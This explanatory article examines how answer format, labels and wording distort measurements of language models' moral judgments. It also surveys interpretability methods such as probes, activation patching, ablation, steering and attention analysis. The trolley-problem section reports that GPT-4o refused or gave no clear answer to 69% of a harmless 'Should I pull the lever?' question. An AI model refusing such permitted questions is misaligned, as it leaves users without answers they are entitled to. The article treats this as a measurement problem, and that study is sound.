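| They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store. | Opposition | Support for the robbery |

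Elkins and Chun asked for 30 answers to each proposal and calculated the share that counted as support. Their index of fragility is the highest of the four shares minus the lowest. A model that always supports the robbery answers the four proposals with "agree", "disagree", "agree" and "disagree". Its share is 100% each time, so its index is 0. A model that always opposes the robbery also scores 0.

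A model that answers "disagree" to everything has shares of 0%, 100%, 0% and 100%, which gives it an index of 1, the worst possible score. The index detects inconsistent answers whatever their cause, and nothing in these answers shows that the model's view of the robbery changed, or that it had one.

The scoring also counts a rejection of "should not" as support for the act. This inference is too strong, because someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can reject both "they should" and "they should not". Only the first two proposals come close to a pure reversal. For the last two, rejecting the negated version is even weaker evidence of support for the act. For example, a reader may reject "They should not save their daughter…" because parents should save their children, without having decided that they should commit robbery to do it.

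It is hard to write two versions of a moral question that are truly equivalent. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared two versions, which they describe as logically equivalent, of a vote in which people's lives depend on how many choose option B. One version includes a guarantee that anyone who chooses option A will survive. The other leaves out that guarantee and adds that everyone survives if more than half choose B. A careful reader could infer most of what each version omits, but the stated facts differ, so a difference in votes would not be a pure framing effect.

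### Small models mostly answered "disagree"

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tests 16 models on the same 14 dilemmas and four kinds of proposal. Nearly all of these models also appear in the 23-model audit, so the two papers are best treated as one body of evidence. The table gives the share of answers that counted as support for the act, with the share of "agree" answers, inferred from the scoring, in brackets.

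| Proposal | Four small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They should do it | 24% (24%) | 25% (25%) | 37% (37%) |
| They should not do it | 77% (23%) | 34% (66%) | 21% (79%) |
| They should reach the goal even if they must do it | 31% (31%) | 32% (32%) | 39% (39%) |
| They should not reach the goal if they must do it | 100% (0%) | 57% (43%) | 44% (56%) |

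Support among the small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) rose from 24% to 77% when "not" appeared and to 100% after the last proposal. Elkins and Chun suggest that such models respond to words like "rob" without fully processing the negation.

In the raw answers, the small models disagreed with about three-quarters of both the plain and the negated proposals, and with all of the last kind. A simpler explanation may be a strong bias towards the word "disagree", which would produce roughly this pattern even in a model that understood every sentence.

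The two explanations predict different answers when a model favours the act. If it overlooks "not", it should agree with both "they should" and "they should not". In one dilemma, a soldier is ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models' answers counted as support for firing 100% of the time, both when the proposal was plain and when it was negated. Under Elkins and Chun's scoring, this means that the models agreed the soldier should fire and disagreed that the soldier should not, which is the right way to handle a negation. Elkins and Chun nevertheless take the result as evidence that the models ignored the negation.

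The robbery case supports the same conclusion. The small models agreed with robbing the store 52% of the time and with not robbing it 0% of the time. A model that overlooked "not" would agree with both equally often. The US commercial models' answers are harder to explain. They rejected "should not rob" in 98% of answers, but they always accepted that the parents should not save their daughter if it meant robbing the store. Neither favouring one word nor overlooking "not" would produce both results.

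Elkins and Chun had two trained annotators read a sample of 198 responses, including the explanation that followed each answer. The annotators classified each response as supporting the act, opposing it, calling it permissible but not required, being uncertain, or refusing to answer. Of the 102 responses that the agree/disagree scoring had counted as support, 39 (38%) belonged in another category, and 25 of those opposed the act.

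The explanation contradicted the answer in 13% of the sample. The rate was 32% for the small open models, 4.5% for the US models and 3.0% for the Chinese models. The prompt required the answer before the explanation, so the small models often answered "disagree" and then gave reasons to agree.

When Elkins and Chun weighted the human-coded responses to represent the full set, real support for the act was 34% after the plain proposal, 26% after its negation and 42% after the last proposal. Under binary scoring, averaged over the 16 models, the figures were about 28%, 42% and 65%. Simple negation therefore raised support by 14 points under binary scoring but lowered it by 8 points under human coding.

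The human figures are rough because the published percentages imply that only 48 of the 198 coded responses came from affirmative proposals, and because individual reversals in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall rate. Elkins and Chun conclude that the instability is real but that forced binary answers exaggerate it. The coded sample is much clearer evidence of the exaggeration than of a large change of view under simple negation.

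They also consider whether coherent answers could explain the swing, since a model that finds an act merely permissible may reject both proposals. The annotators found only one such response in 198. But another 23 expressed uncertainty or refused, and having to choose "agree" or "disagree" made those models appear to support one side when they had given no verdict.

Individual scores may also be unreliable, since Gemini 3 Flash has a perfect index of 0.00 in the 23-model audit but 0.18 in the 16-model one.

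### How a label can look like a moral preference

A bias towards one answer can also be mistaken for a moral principle. The Moral Machine experiment asks which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In an earlier study, Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models tens of thousands of these choices, with the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and calculated how strongly each model favoured the young over the old, humans over pets, and so on. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the test on Llama 2 7B Chat with 50,000 scenarios and found nearly the same preferences.

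After they replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. When they instead swapped the labels so that "Case 2" came first, the model strongly preferred "Case 1" regardless of what that case contained.

Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's method had distributed the groups unevenly between the answer labels. If the option that spares the younger group is labeled "(B)" in 60% of scenarios, a model that always answers "(B)" will spare the younger group 60% of the time without considering age. On a balanced set of scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several dimensions.

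Llama 2 is an old, small model, and newer models may not favor one answer letter so crudely. Oh and Demberg found that models answered accurately across prompt variations when the scenario posed no dilemma. A label can more easily change the answer when the model only slightly favors one verdict over the other.

### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that two biases are stronger in models than in people. The first is a "yes-no bias", in which a model too often gives the same answer when asked whether it approves of an act and, separately, whether it opposes it. The second is omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. The two are easy to confuse because "no" is usually also the answer that favours doing nothing.

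Cheung, Maier and Lieder also compared models before and after fine-tuning. A difference between the two versions would show that training changed the answers, but not whether it changed the moral judgment or only the bias toward the word "no". Separating those two explanations calls for experiments inside the model.

A yes/no answer combines a word, its position in the instructions, and a verdict on the question. Huang (2026) separated these in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 dilemmas taken almost entirely from Cheung, Maier and Lieder's materials. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million calls. The basic measure, d, is the probability that a model endorses a course of action when "yes" expresses the endorsement, minus the probability when "no" expresses it. A consistent model scores 0, one that always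 says "yes" scores +1, and one that always says "no" scores −1.

With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking scored −0.91, an almost complete preference for "no". Printing "no" first brought the score to about −0.49. Huang takes the average of the two as the effect of the word, and half their difference as the effect of position:

word = (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70

position = (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

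Both pulls favoured "no" when it came last, and they worked against each other when it came first.

This still leaves open whether the model preferred the word "no" or preferred to reject whatever the question asked. Huang therefore kept the "approve" and "oppose" questions but replaced the answer words with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied which letter meant yes and which letter came first. If the verb "oppose" had changed the model's judgment, the change should have remained with the letters. For Sonnet 4.5, the remaining preference for one verdict was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

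| Model, without extended reasoning | Yes/no score, "yes" first | Due to the word | Due to position | Preference for the affirmative verdict, neutral labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models contradicted themselves very often, and almost all of these contradictions came from the answer format. GPT-5.6 Luna looked consistent with yes/no answers, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm both that it approved of an act and that it opposed it. Presumably a bias towards the word "no" had offset this tendency in the yes/no test. The tendency also appeared when Huang used numbers and symbols as labels.

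Luna's result is the best evidence in this experiment of an effect beyond words and positions, but it depends on how the question is reversed. In a supplementary test, Huang replaced the whole question with one about the alternative course of action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". The preference fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero. Luna may have struggled specifically with questions about opposing something. In any case, a model that both approves of and opposes the same act has not adopted a new moral position.

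Reasoning before answering reduced many of these effects. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's yes/no score shrank from −0.91 to about −0.21. Luna's yes/no score barely changed at higher reasoning settings, but its preference for the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.22. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, so requesting a little reasoning often could not have helped. In the 23-model audit, Elkins and Chun also found a lower index for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 than for the ordinary one (0.23 against 0.48), although the versions may differ in other ways.

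### How an answer can flip while the judgment stays fixed

Huang uses a short equation to describe how a fixed judgment can produce different answers:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

- P is the probability that the model's answer endorses the act, whichever word expresses that.
- θ (theta) is the model's stance, from −1 to +1. Huang estimates it from numerical ratings, as the average acceptability of the act minus that of the alternative. Ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, for example, give θ = 0.5.
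- m is the pull of the answer format, in the same units as θ. If the pull is towards "yes", the sign is plus when "yes" endorses the act and minus when "no" does.
- s sets how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. When s is small, the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other.
- σ is the logistic function, the same curve that turns a verdict gap into a probability.

With θ = 0.5, m = 1 and s = 1, the model endorses the act with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82 when asked "Do you approve?" When asked "Do you oppose?", it endorses the act with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38, so it answers "yes" 62% of the time. It usually answers "yes" to each question, even though θ is the same in both cases.

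An m of 1 is larger than any value Huang measured reliably. The pull of the answer word reached about 0.4 in the configurations with the strongest word effects. More realistic values of m show when this pull matters.

| Stance θ | Pull m | Width s | Endorses the act, "approve" question | Endorses the act, "oppose" question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 82% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 71% | 52% |
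| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The majority answer reverses only when θ lies between −m and m, whatever the value of s, so a strong pull does not show in cases where the model has a firm view. This happened with Gemini 3 Flash. Its average yes/no effects were near zero, but only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it, and according to Huang's fit, its apparent stability comes from large pulls in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning also had average effects near zero, but 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, so its stability is much stronger evidence that the wording has little pull.

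The equation assumes that the judgment stayed fixed, so it can't be used to prove it. A bias of m in the answer would produce the same yes/no answers as a real change of m in the judgment. The main evidence for a fixed judgment is that the effect of the answer word mostly disappears when letters replace "yes" and "no".

Huang also removed the answer words and had the models state in their own words what they would do. Two other models separately classified the decisions. Both classifiers found a clear commitment in 97.5% of responses, and they agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored. Classifying free replies worked much less well in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit experiment, but the models there had not been asked to decide.

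For a typical configuration, the stance in these free responses correlated at 0.87 across dilemmas with the stance from the ratings, so the models ranked the dilemmas similarly with either method. This agreement alone can't establish that ratings are free of bias, because a correlation would miss a uniform shift in one direction. Huang's rating questions varied in wording and scale, and the estimated stance typically moved by about 0.14, far less than the largest yes/no effects.

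### Refusals in the trolley problem

A yes/no count can also mislead if it leaves out responses that are neither. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that an OpenAI reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, meaning it more often chose to save the greater number. In their trolley prompt, they named the problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich repeated the test in March 2026 with several versions of the prompt (*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, 2026).

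GPT-4o said "yes" to the original question in 14% of responses and "no" in 17%, and it refused or gave no clear answer in the other 69%. When Himmelreich asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", it said "yes" in 99% of responses. Most of the 85-point increase therefore comes from GPT-4o giving a clear answer where it previously had not, rather than from changing its answer from "no" to "yes".

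The safety refusals seem to have depended on both asking for advice and naming a famous dilemma without describing it. Himmelreich attributes them to the advisory phrase "Should I", but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o said "yes" 100% of the time when another version of the prompt replaced the name of the trolley problem with a full description of the situation.

The two questions also differ in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. In the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge, GPT-4o-mini answered that the user should push in 7% of responses and that pushing was permissible in 92%. Those answers could be consistent with each other. But in the trolley problem, GPT-4o-mini kept answering "yes" when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant, so its answers are weak evidence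 of any view. GPT-4o did not endorse pushing under any of the four prompts.

Reversing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" left GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers to the original trolley question at 14%. Nine days earlier, however, the same version had answered "yes" to the identical prompt 30% of the time. Himmelreich suspects that a change in the safety filters or other software around the model caused the drop.

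### What a sound test has to vary

To test whether a model thinks Marta was right to report Ivo's false taxi claim, researchers should ask separately whether it approves of her decision and whether it opposes it. Each question should appear with the answer options in both orders and with the meanings of neutral labels such as "A" and "B" swapped, for eight prompts in total. Adding questions about the alternative course ("Should she have stayed silent?") would show whether a result depends on the word "oppose", as Luna's result did. Ratings and free-text decisions provide a check that doesn't rely on the same answer words.

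The cases need to include close calls, because firm verdicts hide the effect of the format. Refusals and uncertain answers need their own category. The experimenter should also collect responses to all versions during the same period, so that an unannounced change to the service doesn't look like an effect of wording.

To test whether a retelling changes the model's judgment, the experimenter can run all eight prompts on both the original story and the new version. A bias towards a word, label or position then affects both stories, so a shift that appears across the formats is much better evidence that the retelling caused it than a shift in only one.

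## How can one tell which part of a model causes the shift?

When a retelling shifts a verdict in every answer format, something inside the model must respond to the difference between the two tellings. Researchers look for it with seven main tools. Attention weights, token-relevance scores, probes and the logit lens describe what happens during a normal run. Activation patching, ablation and steering change the model's activity, so they give better evidence about causes. One pair of prompts is enough to explain all seven:

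- Sympathetic telling: Ivo claimed £40 for a taxi ride he never took. Marta, who had shared an office with him for six years, told their manager the truth about it. Was it permissible for her to tell?
- Condemning telling: Ivo claimed £40 for a taxi ride he never took. Marta, who had shared an office with him for six years, snitched on him to their manager. Was it permissible for her to tell?

Suppose a model's verdict gap (Yes minus No) is +2 after the sympathetic telling and −6 after the condemning one. The framing effect is the difference between them, which is 8.

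### Reading the model without changing it

Attention weights show which tokens a head reads from. If a head at the final token puts 40% of its weight on "snitched", it can copy information about that word to the position where the model produces its answer. The weight doesn't show what information the head copies or whether later layers use it, and researchers disagree about how far attention can explain an output.

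An attention weight also has to be compared with a baseline. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examined, in each of 14 models, ten attention heads that affect how the model completes prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". These heads put a median of 28% of their attention on "is morally", but the average head put 15% there.

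Token-relevance scores estimate how much each word matters to the answer. A common version multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the verdict gap with respect to that vector. The gradient measures how fast the gap would change if the vector changed slightly. A large negative score for "snitched" suggests that the word lowers the gap, but it doesn't show which head or layer is responsible. The score also assumes that the gap changes at a constant rate as the vector changes. If harsh wording has already pushed the gap as low as it will go, a slight change to "snitched" makes no difference, and the word can score near zero even though replacing it would flip the verdict.

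A similar score for heads, direct logit attribution, measures how much a head's output adds directly to the difference between the answer scores. In Liga and colleagues' models, the ten heads directly contributed a median of only 2.2%, yet removing their output reduced the models' preference for the better act by 23%. Most of their influence must have passed through later components, which the direct score does not measure.

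A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states. To build one for framing, researchers collect many pairs of tellings, label each hidden state "sympathetic" or "condemning", train the classifier on most of the dilemmas and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows the hidden state contains information about the framing, but the verdict may not depend on that information. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop paper, a probe on the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 3 4B distinguished sympathetic from condemning tellings with 92% accuracy, but the average verdict gap differed between the tellings by only 0.04.

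This can happen because the probe and the model may read different parts of the hidden state. Imagine a hidden state with two entries: t, which is +1 after a sympathetic telling and −1 after a condemning one, and v, which records how acceptable the act is. Suppose the rest of the model computes the gap as

g = 0·t + 2·v

A probe can read the framing perfectly from t, but changing t has no effect on the answer. A pretrained model is likely to store t anyway, because the tone of a story helps predict its next words.

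A probe's success doesn't show that a component is important, either. Liga and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise which of five standards, such as morality or etiquette, a prompt concerned. The classifiers were right 83% of the time, whether they were given the output of the ten heads or of ten heads chosen at random.

The logit lens, which Hwang and colleagues used on their framed cases, measures the verdict more directly because it computes a verdict gap from the hidden state at every layer. If the gaps for the two Marta prompts start to differ at layer 20, then by that layer the difference is in a form that the output stage can use. Earlier layers may hold the same information in a form that later layers must convert before the output stage can use it.

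Researchers need to follow both versions of a prompt, because a change in one may be shared by the other. Liga and colleagues saw the verdict on the more acceptable version temporarily reverse in the late layers. Most of this was a shift in both versions' scores together, and the difference between them changed much less.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an internal state can change the answer. The procedure, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, takes three runs:

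1. In the clean run, the model reads the sympathetic telling and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupt run, the model reads the condemning telling and the experimenter records the verdict gap.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the condemning telling again, but the experimenter replaces one activation, such as the hidden state at the final token after layer 20, with the saved one.

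The names "clean" and "corrupt" come from factual tasks, where one prompt has the right answer. Here they are only labels. The recovery R measures how far the patch moves the answer from one telling's gap towards the other's:

R = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

If the patched gap is −2, then

R = (−2 − (−6)) / (2 − (−6)) = 4 / 8 = 0.5

The patch recovers half of the framing effect. An R of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an R of 1 means it restored the whole sympathetic gap. A negative R means the gap moved in the wrong direction.

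At R = 0.5 the model still answers "No", since the probability of "Yes" has risen only from 0.2% to 12%. If R were calculated from probabilities instead of gaps, it would be only 0.13, and a second patch that moved the gap by the same amount, from −2 to +2, would seem to cause nearly all of the shift. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences because components add to the hidden state, so their contributions to the gap are roughly additive too.

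R becomes unreliable when the two tellings produce similar gaps, a problem that *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) describes for the same formula. If the tellings produce gaps of 0.1 and 0, a patched gap of 0.5 gives an R of 5. The recovery figures in *Decoded but Unused* therefore cover only dilemmas whose two gaps differ by at least 2. This makes the figures more stable but limits them to cases with a sizeable framing effect.

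A patch can also produce a high R by damaging the model. If the patch disrupts the model so badly that it no longer favours either answer, the gap rises from −6 to 0 and R is 0.75, even though the patch carried no information about the sympathetic framing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately. Patching in a hidden state from an unrelated story would be another useful control.

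The experiment should also run in reverse, with condemning activations copied into the sympathetic run. Suppose the model approves of Marta's report only if two heads both carry the sympathetic signal. Copying one head's sympathetic output into the condemning run has no effect because the other head's signal is still missing, but copying one head's condemning output into the sympathetic run removes the approval. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the forward patch tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, and the reverse patch tests whether it is necessary. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the average of both directions. In this example, the forward effect of 0 and the reverse effect of 1 would average to 0.5, which doesn't show that the head is necessary but not sufficient.

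Even a genuine R of 1 may give little information about where the effect began. After the last layer, the hidden state at the final token determines the answer, so copying it always gives R = 1. High recovery at an earlier layer shows that the framing has affected that token's hidden state by then, but any earlier component could have caused this. Patching individual attention heads narrows down the possible components.

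Patching also traces only what differs between the prompts. A head that processes "permissible" identically in both runs may be essential to the verdict and still have an R of 0. If the condemning version also mentioned that Ivo had already repaid the money, patching would trace that fact along with the tone.

Copying activations at every token requires the two tellings to line up token by token, which longer retellings rarely do. In about 26 of Liga and colleagues' 73 original moral pairs, the two versions had different numbers of tokens. This misalignment produced a spurious difference in how the effect built up across layers. Copying activations only at the final token avoids the problem.

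### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many prompts, so the output is the same for both tellings. If the difference between the Marta prompts then shrinks from 8 to 5, part of the framing effect depended on that head. If both gaps fall by 3 instead, the difference is still 8, so the head affects the verdict but not the framing effect.

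Removing almost any part of a model may have some effect, so Liga and colleagues compared removing their ten heads with removing each of 20 random sets of ten. In 10 of the 14 models, removing the chosen heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets when moral prompts ended in "morally".

A small effect from disabling a head doesn't prove that the head is unimportant, because some models have backup heads that take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. A head that normally adds 1 to the verdict gap would then appear to add only 0.3.

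Steering adds a chosen vector v to the hidden state h, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

For framing, v could be the average hidden state after sympathetic tellings minus the average after condemning ones, calculated from other dilemmas. If adding v to the condemning run raises the gap from −6 to +1, that direction can change the verdict. This doesn't show that it does so when nobody intervenes.

The size of the added vector matters as well. When Liga and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B with strengths from −3 to 3, its moral score varied by 0.48. Steering in 20 random directions varied the score by 0.12 on average, but one direction varied it by 0.35. At strength 3, the added vector was about half as long as the hidden state, so even steering in a random direction changed the hidden state substantially.

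They also found a direction in each of the 14 models that shifted judgments of moral acts, manners and even harvests. A vector that makes a model approve of Marta may therefore raise approval in general, with no special connection to the framing. A more specific test would be to remove the direction from both runs and check whether the two gaps move closer together.

### Choosing and comparing components

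A model has hundreds of heads, and some will look important by chance. Testing the chosen heads on the same prompts used to select them repeats those chance results. Liga and colleagues found the same problem with features, directions in the hidden state that a separate network learns to identify. Two measures of how specific some features were to moral prompts fell from 17.85 and 19.56 to 1.92 and 1.49 after correcting for the selection.

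Testing on new prompts is necessary but may not be enough. A model uses its attention heads somewhat differently on any two sets of prompts, so heads chosen on moral prompts may slightly favour other moral prompts regardless of what they respond to. For comparison, Liga and colleagues also chose heads on prompts about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. On new prompts ending in "morally", the heads chosen for morality favoured moral prompts by a ratio of 1.04, and the comparison heads favoured their own kind of prompt by 1.01. The morality heads therefore had almost no advantage beyond what selection produces. A framing study could make the same comparison using heads chosen on neutral paraphrases.

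Control prompts cause a different problem if their sentence frame, the fixed text around the part that varies, doesn't match that of the moral prompts. Liga and colleagues' original moral prompts ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in "is typically". In Llama 3.2 1B, 91 features seemed to respond to moral content until the team swapped the endings. The table gives the features' average activation.

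| Content | Ends in "morally" | Ends in "typically" or a similar word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The features varied mostly with the last word. A framing study would have the same problem if it compared versions of a story that end in "Was it permissible?" with controls that end in "Was it raining?"

Raw effects can make nearly every head look special. In the same model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger patching effect on moral prompts than on controls. But the effects were larger across the board, by a factor of 2.25 on average. With controls that used the "is morally" frame and the same answer words, the factor was only 1.03. To remove such overall differences, Liga and colleagues divide each head's effect by the total for the same pair of prompts:

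share of a head = |effect of that head| / sum of |effects| of all heads

Suppose two heads move one answer by 0.2 and 0.8, and another answer by 0.4 and 1.6. Both raw effects double, but the heads' shares of the total effect stay at 20% and 80%. For the head that stood out most in Llama 3.2 1B, the ratio of moral to control effects fell from 4.64 to 2.41 when shares replaced raw effects.

Framing studies need the correction when they compare framed pairs with neutral paraphrases, because a strong retelling shifts the gap more and may enlarge every head's effect. But shares discard an effect's size and sign, so they can't show how much of a framing shift a head causes.

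### When the intervention creates the result

Zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, can push a model outside its normal range. Suppose a head's output, simplified to one number, is 6 after the sympathetic telling and 4 after the condemning one. Mean ablation replaces both with their average, 5. Zero ablation replaces both with 0, a value the head never produces, and later layers that depend on receiving about 5 may malfunction. The verdict could then change for reasons unrelated to the framing.

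Zhang and Nanda found signs of a similar problem when they corrupted prompts with random noise. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". With the noise, an attention head that normally helps with this task appeared to hinder it. This didn't happen when they swapped one name for another instead.

Subspace patching replaces the hidden state along only one direction, or a few, and leaves the rest alone. It is more precise than replacing the whole state, but it can point to the wrong place. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. In a version adapted to the Marta prompts, x is +2 for the sympathetic telling and −6 for the condemning one, and the network computes

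h = (x, 0, x)

g = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first entry varies with the framing but cannot affect the gap. The second could affect the gap but is always 0. Only the third does any work. Now patch the condemning run along the direction that combines the first two entries equally. The patch adds 4 to each of them:

(−6, 0, −6) → (−2, 4, −6)

g = 2·4 − 6 = +2

R is 1, even though neither entry contributed to the framing effect in the ordinary runs. The patch used the variation in the first entry to activate the second.

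Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. Patching one whole feed-forward block strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching a single learned direction inside the block weakened it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. If the model really used a direction, its effect should survive this removal. A direction they found in the hidden state kept most of its effect, which fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

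In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note that Wu and colleagues dispute this explanation. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check that doesn't depend on it, which is to compare every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts shift the answer in the opposite direction. In one example, a learned direction moved a small model's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did.

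Training a direction to change the answer as much as possible tends to select such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. If a learned framing direction has an R of 1.4 and the whole hidden state has an R of 1, the extra 0.4 is not evidence that the direction isolates the framing better.

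## Do attention patterns over the input words explain the shift?

Framing effects might occur because rewording a story changes which words the model attends to, and this changes its verdict. In the condemning version of Marta's story, heads at the final token might attend mostly to "snitched" and little to the taxi ride that never happened. The sympathetic version has no such word, so the same heads might attend more to Ivo's false claim, and the model would approve of Marta's report.

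To test this idea, one has to separate two things that determine a head's output. For each token it can read, a head has an attention weight α and a value vector v, which is the information it would copy from that token. The output is the weighted sum:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

A new telling can change the weights, the values or both, and only a change in the weights is a change of attention. Imagine a head that affects the verdict only by reading the phrase about what Marta did. It puts 20% of its attention there after the sympathetic telling and 30% after the condemning one. At full attention, the sympathetic phrase would raise the verdict gap by 5 and the condemning phrase would lower it by 10. An experimenter who could mix the weights of one run with the values of the other would see these contributions:

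| Weights from | Values from | Contribution to the verdict gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sympathetic telling | Sympathetic telling | 0.2 × 5 = +1 |
| Condemning telling | Condemning telling | 0.3 × (−10) = −3 |
| Sympathetic telling | Condemning telling | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 |
| Condemning telling | Sympathetic telling | 0.3 × 5 = +1.5 |

This head accounts for 4 points of the framing effect. Restoring the sympathetic weights in the condemning run recovers only 1 of those points, and using the condemning weights in the sympathetic run makes the judgment slightly more favourable to Marta. Most of the head's effect comes from what the phrase contains rather than how much attention it gets. The head's attention to the phrase is still 50% higher after the harsher wording, which could easily be mistaken for the cause in a plot of the attention weights.

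### Can attention weights explain an answer?

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's answers before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) studied small neural networks trained for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. These networks read a text in both directions and then used a single attention layer to weight its words. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the answer, other measures of importance should also rank the heavily weighted words highly, and moving the weight to different words should change the answer.

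The first expectation held only weakly. On a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, so the two measures put a random pair of words in the same order roughly 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that context causes the difference. When the vector at each word also contains information about the words around it, attention to that position is not attention to that word alone. This also applies to attention in every layer of a language model after the first.

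In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the trained networks' attention weights directly. In one negative review, the network put much of its attention on "waste", as in "what a waste of time". They found a very different set of weights, emphasising "was", that produced essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights over the words of this review changed the prediction by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. One exception was a network that identified diabetes from hospital notes. Shuffling its weights often changed a positive result, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive.

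Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the second test. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. Some of the tasks also barely needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered performance on a news-sorting task only from 0.964 to 0.960 (where 1 is perfect), so it isn't surprising that changing the weights had little effect there.

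Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. This worked, although the weights differed less from the originals than the ones set by hand. To test whether the new weights were as good, they gave them to a simple network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the deliberately different ones, so the original weights contained information about which words were useful. On a task about types of anaemia, though, the different weights did just as well (0.932 against 0.931).

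Much of the disagreement depends on what an explanation is for. A plausible explanation only has to make sense to a person, while a faithful one has to identify what produced the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter think that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but they agree that their results should worry anyone looking to attention for a single faithful one. Finding the cause of a framing effect requires a faithful explanation, so the two papers disagree less about this use of attention than their titles suggest.

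*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that researchers should measure how much each input word matters with methods designed for that purpose, such as gradient-based relevance scores. These scores have problems too, as in the example where "snitched" scores near zero. A later survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), said the debate over attention was unlikely to end soon. The early experiments also involved a single attention layer right before the decision. A language model has hundreds of heads spread over many layers, and most of them feed other components, so their weights are connected to the verdict much less directly.

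### The attention that goes to the first token

An attention head has to distribute exactly 100% of its attention, even when nothing in the text is useful to it. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the surplus goes to the first token in almost every trained model. That token is normally a start-of-text marker with no meaning of its own, and researchers call a token that absorbs the surplus an attention sink. The paper cites a model with 15 billion parameters that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token on average, and 83% in one layer. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in texts of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave the first one more than half of its attention in every layer except the bottom two.

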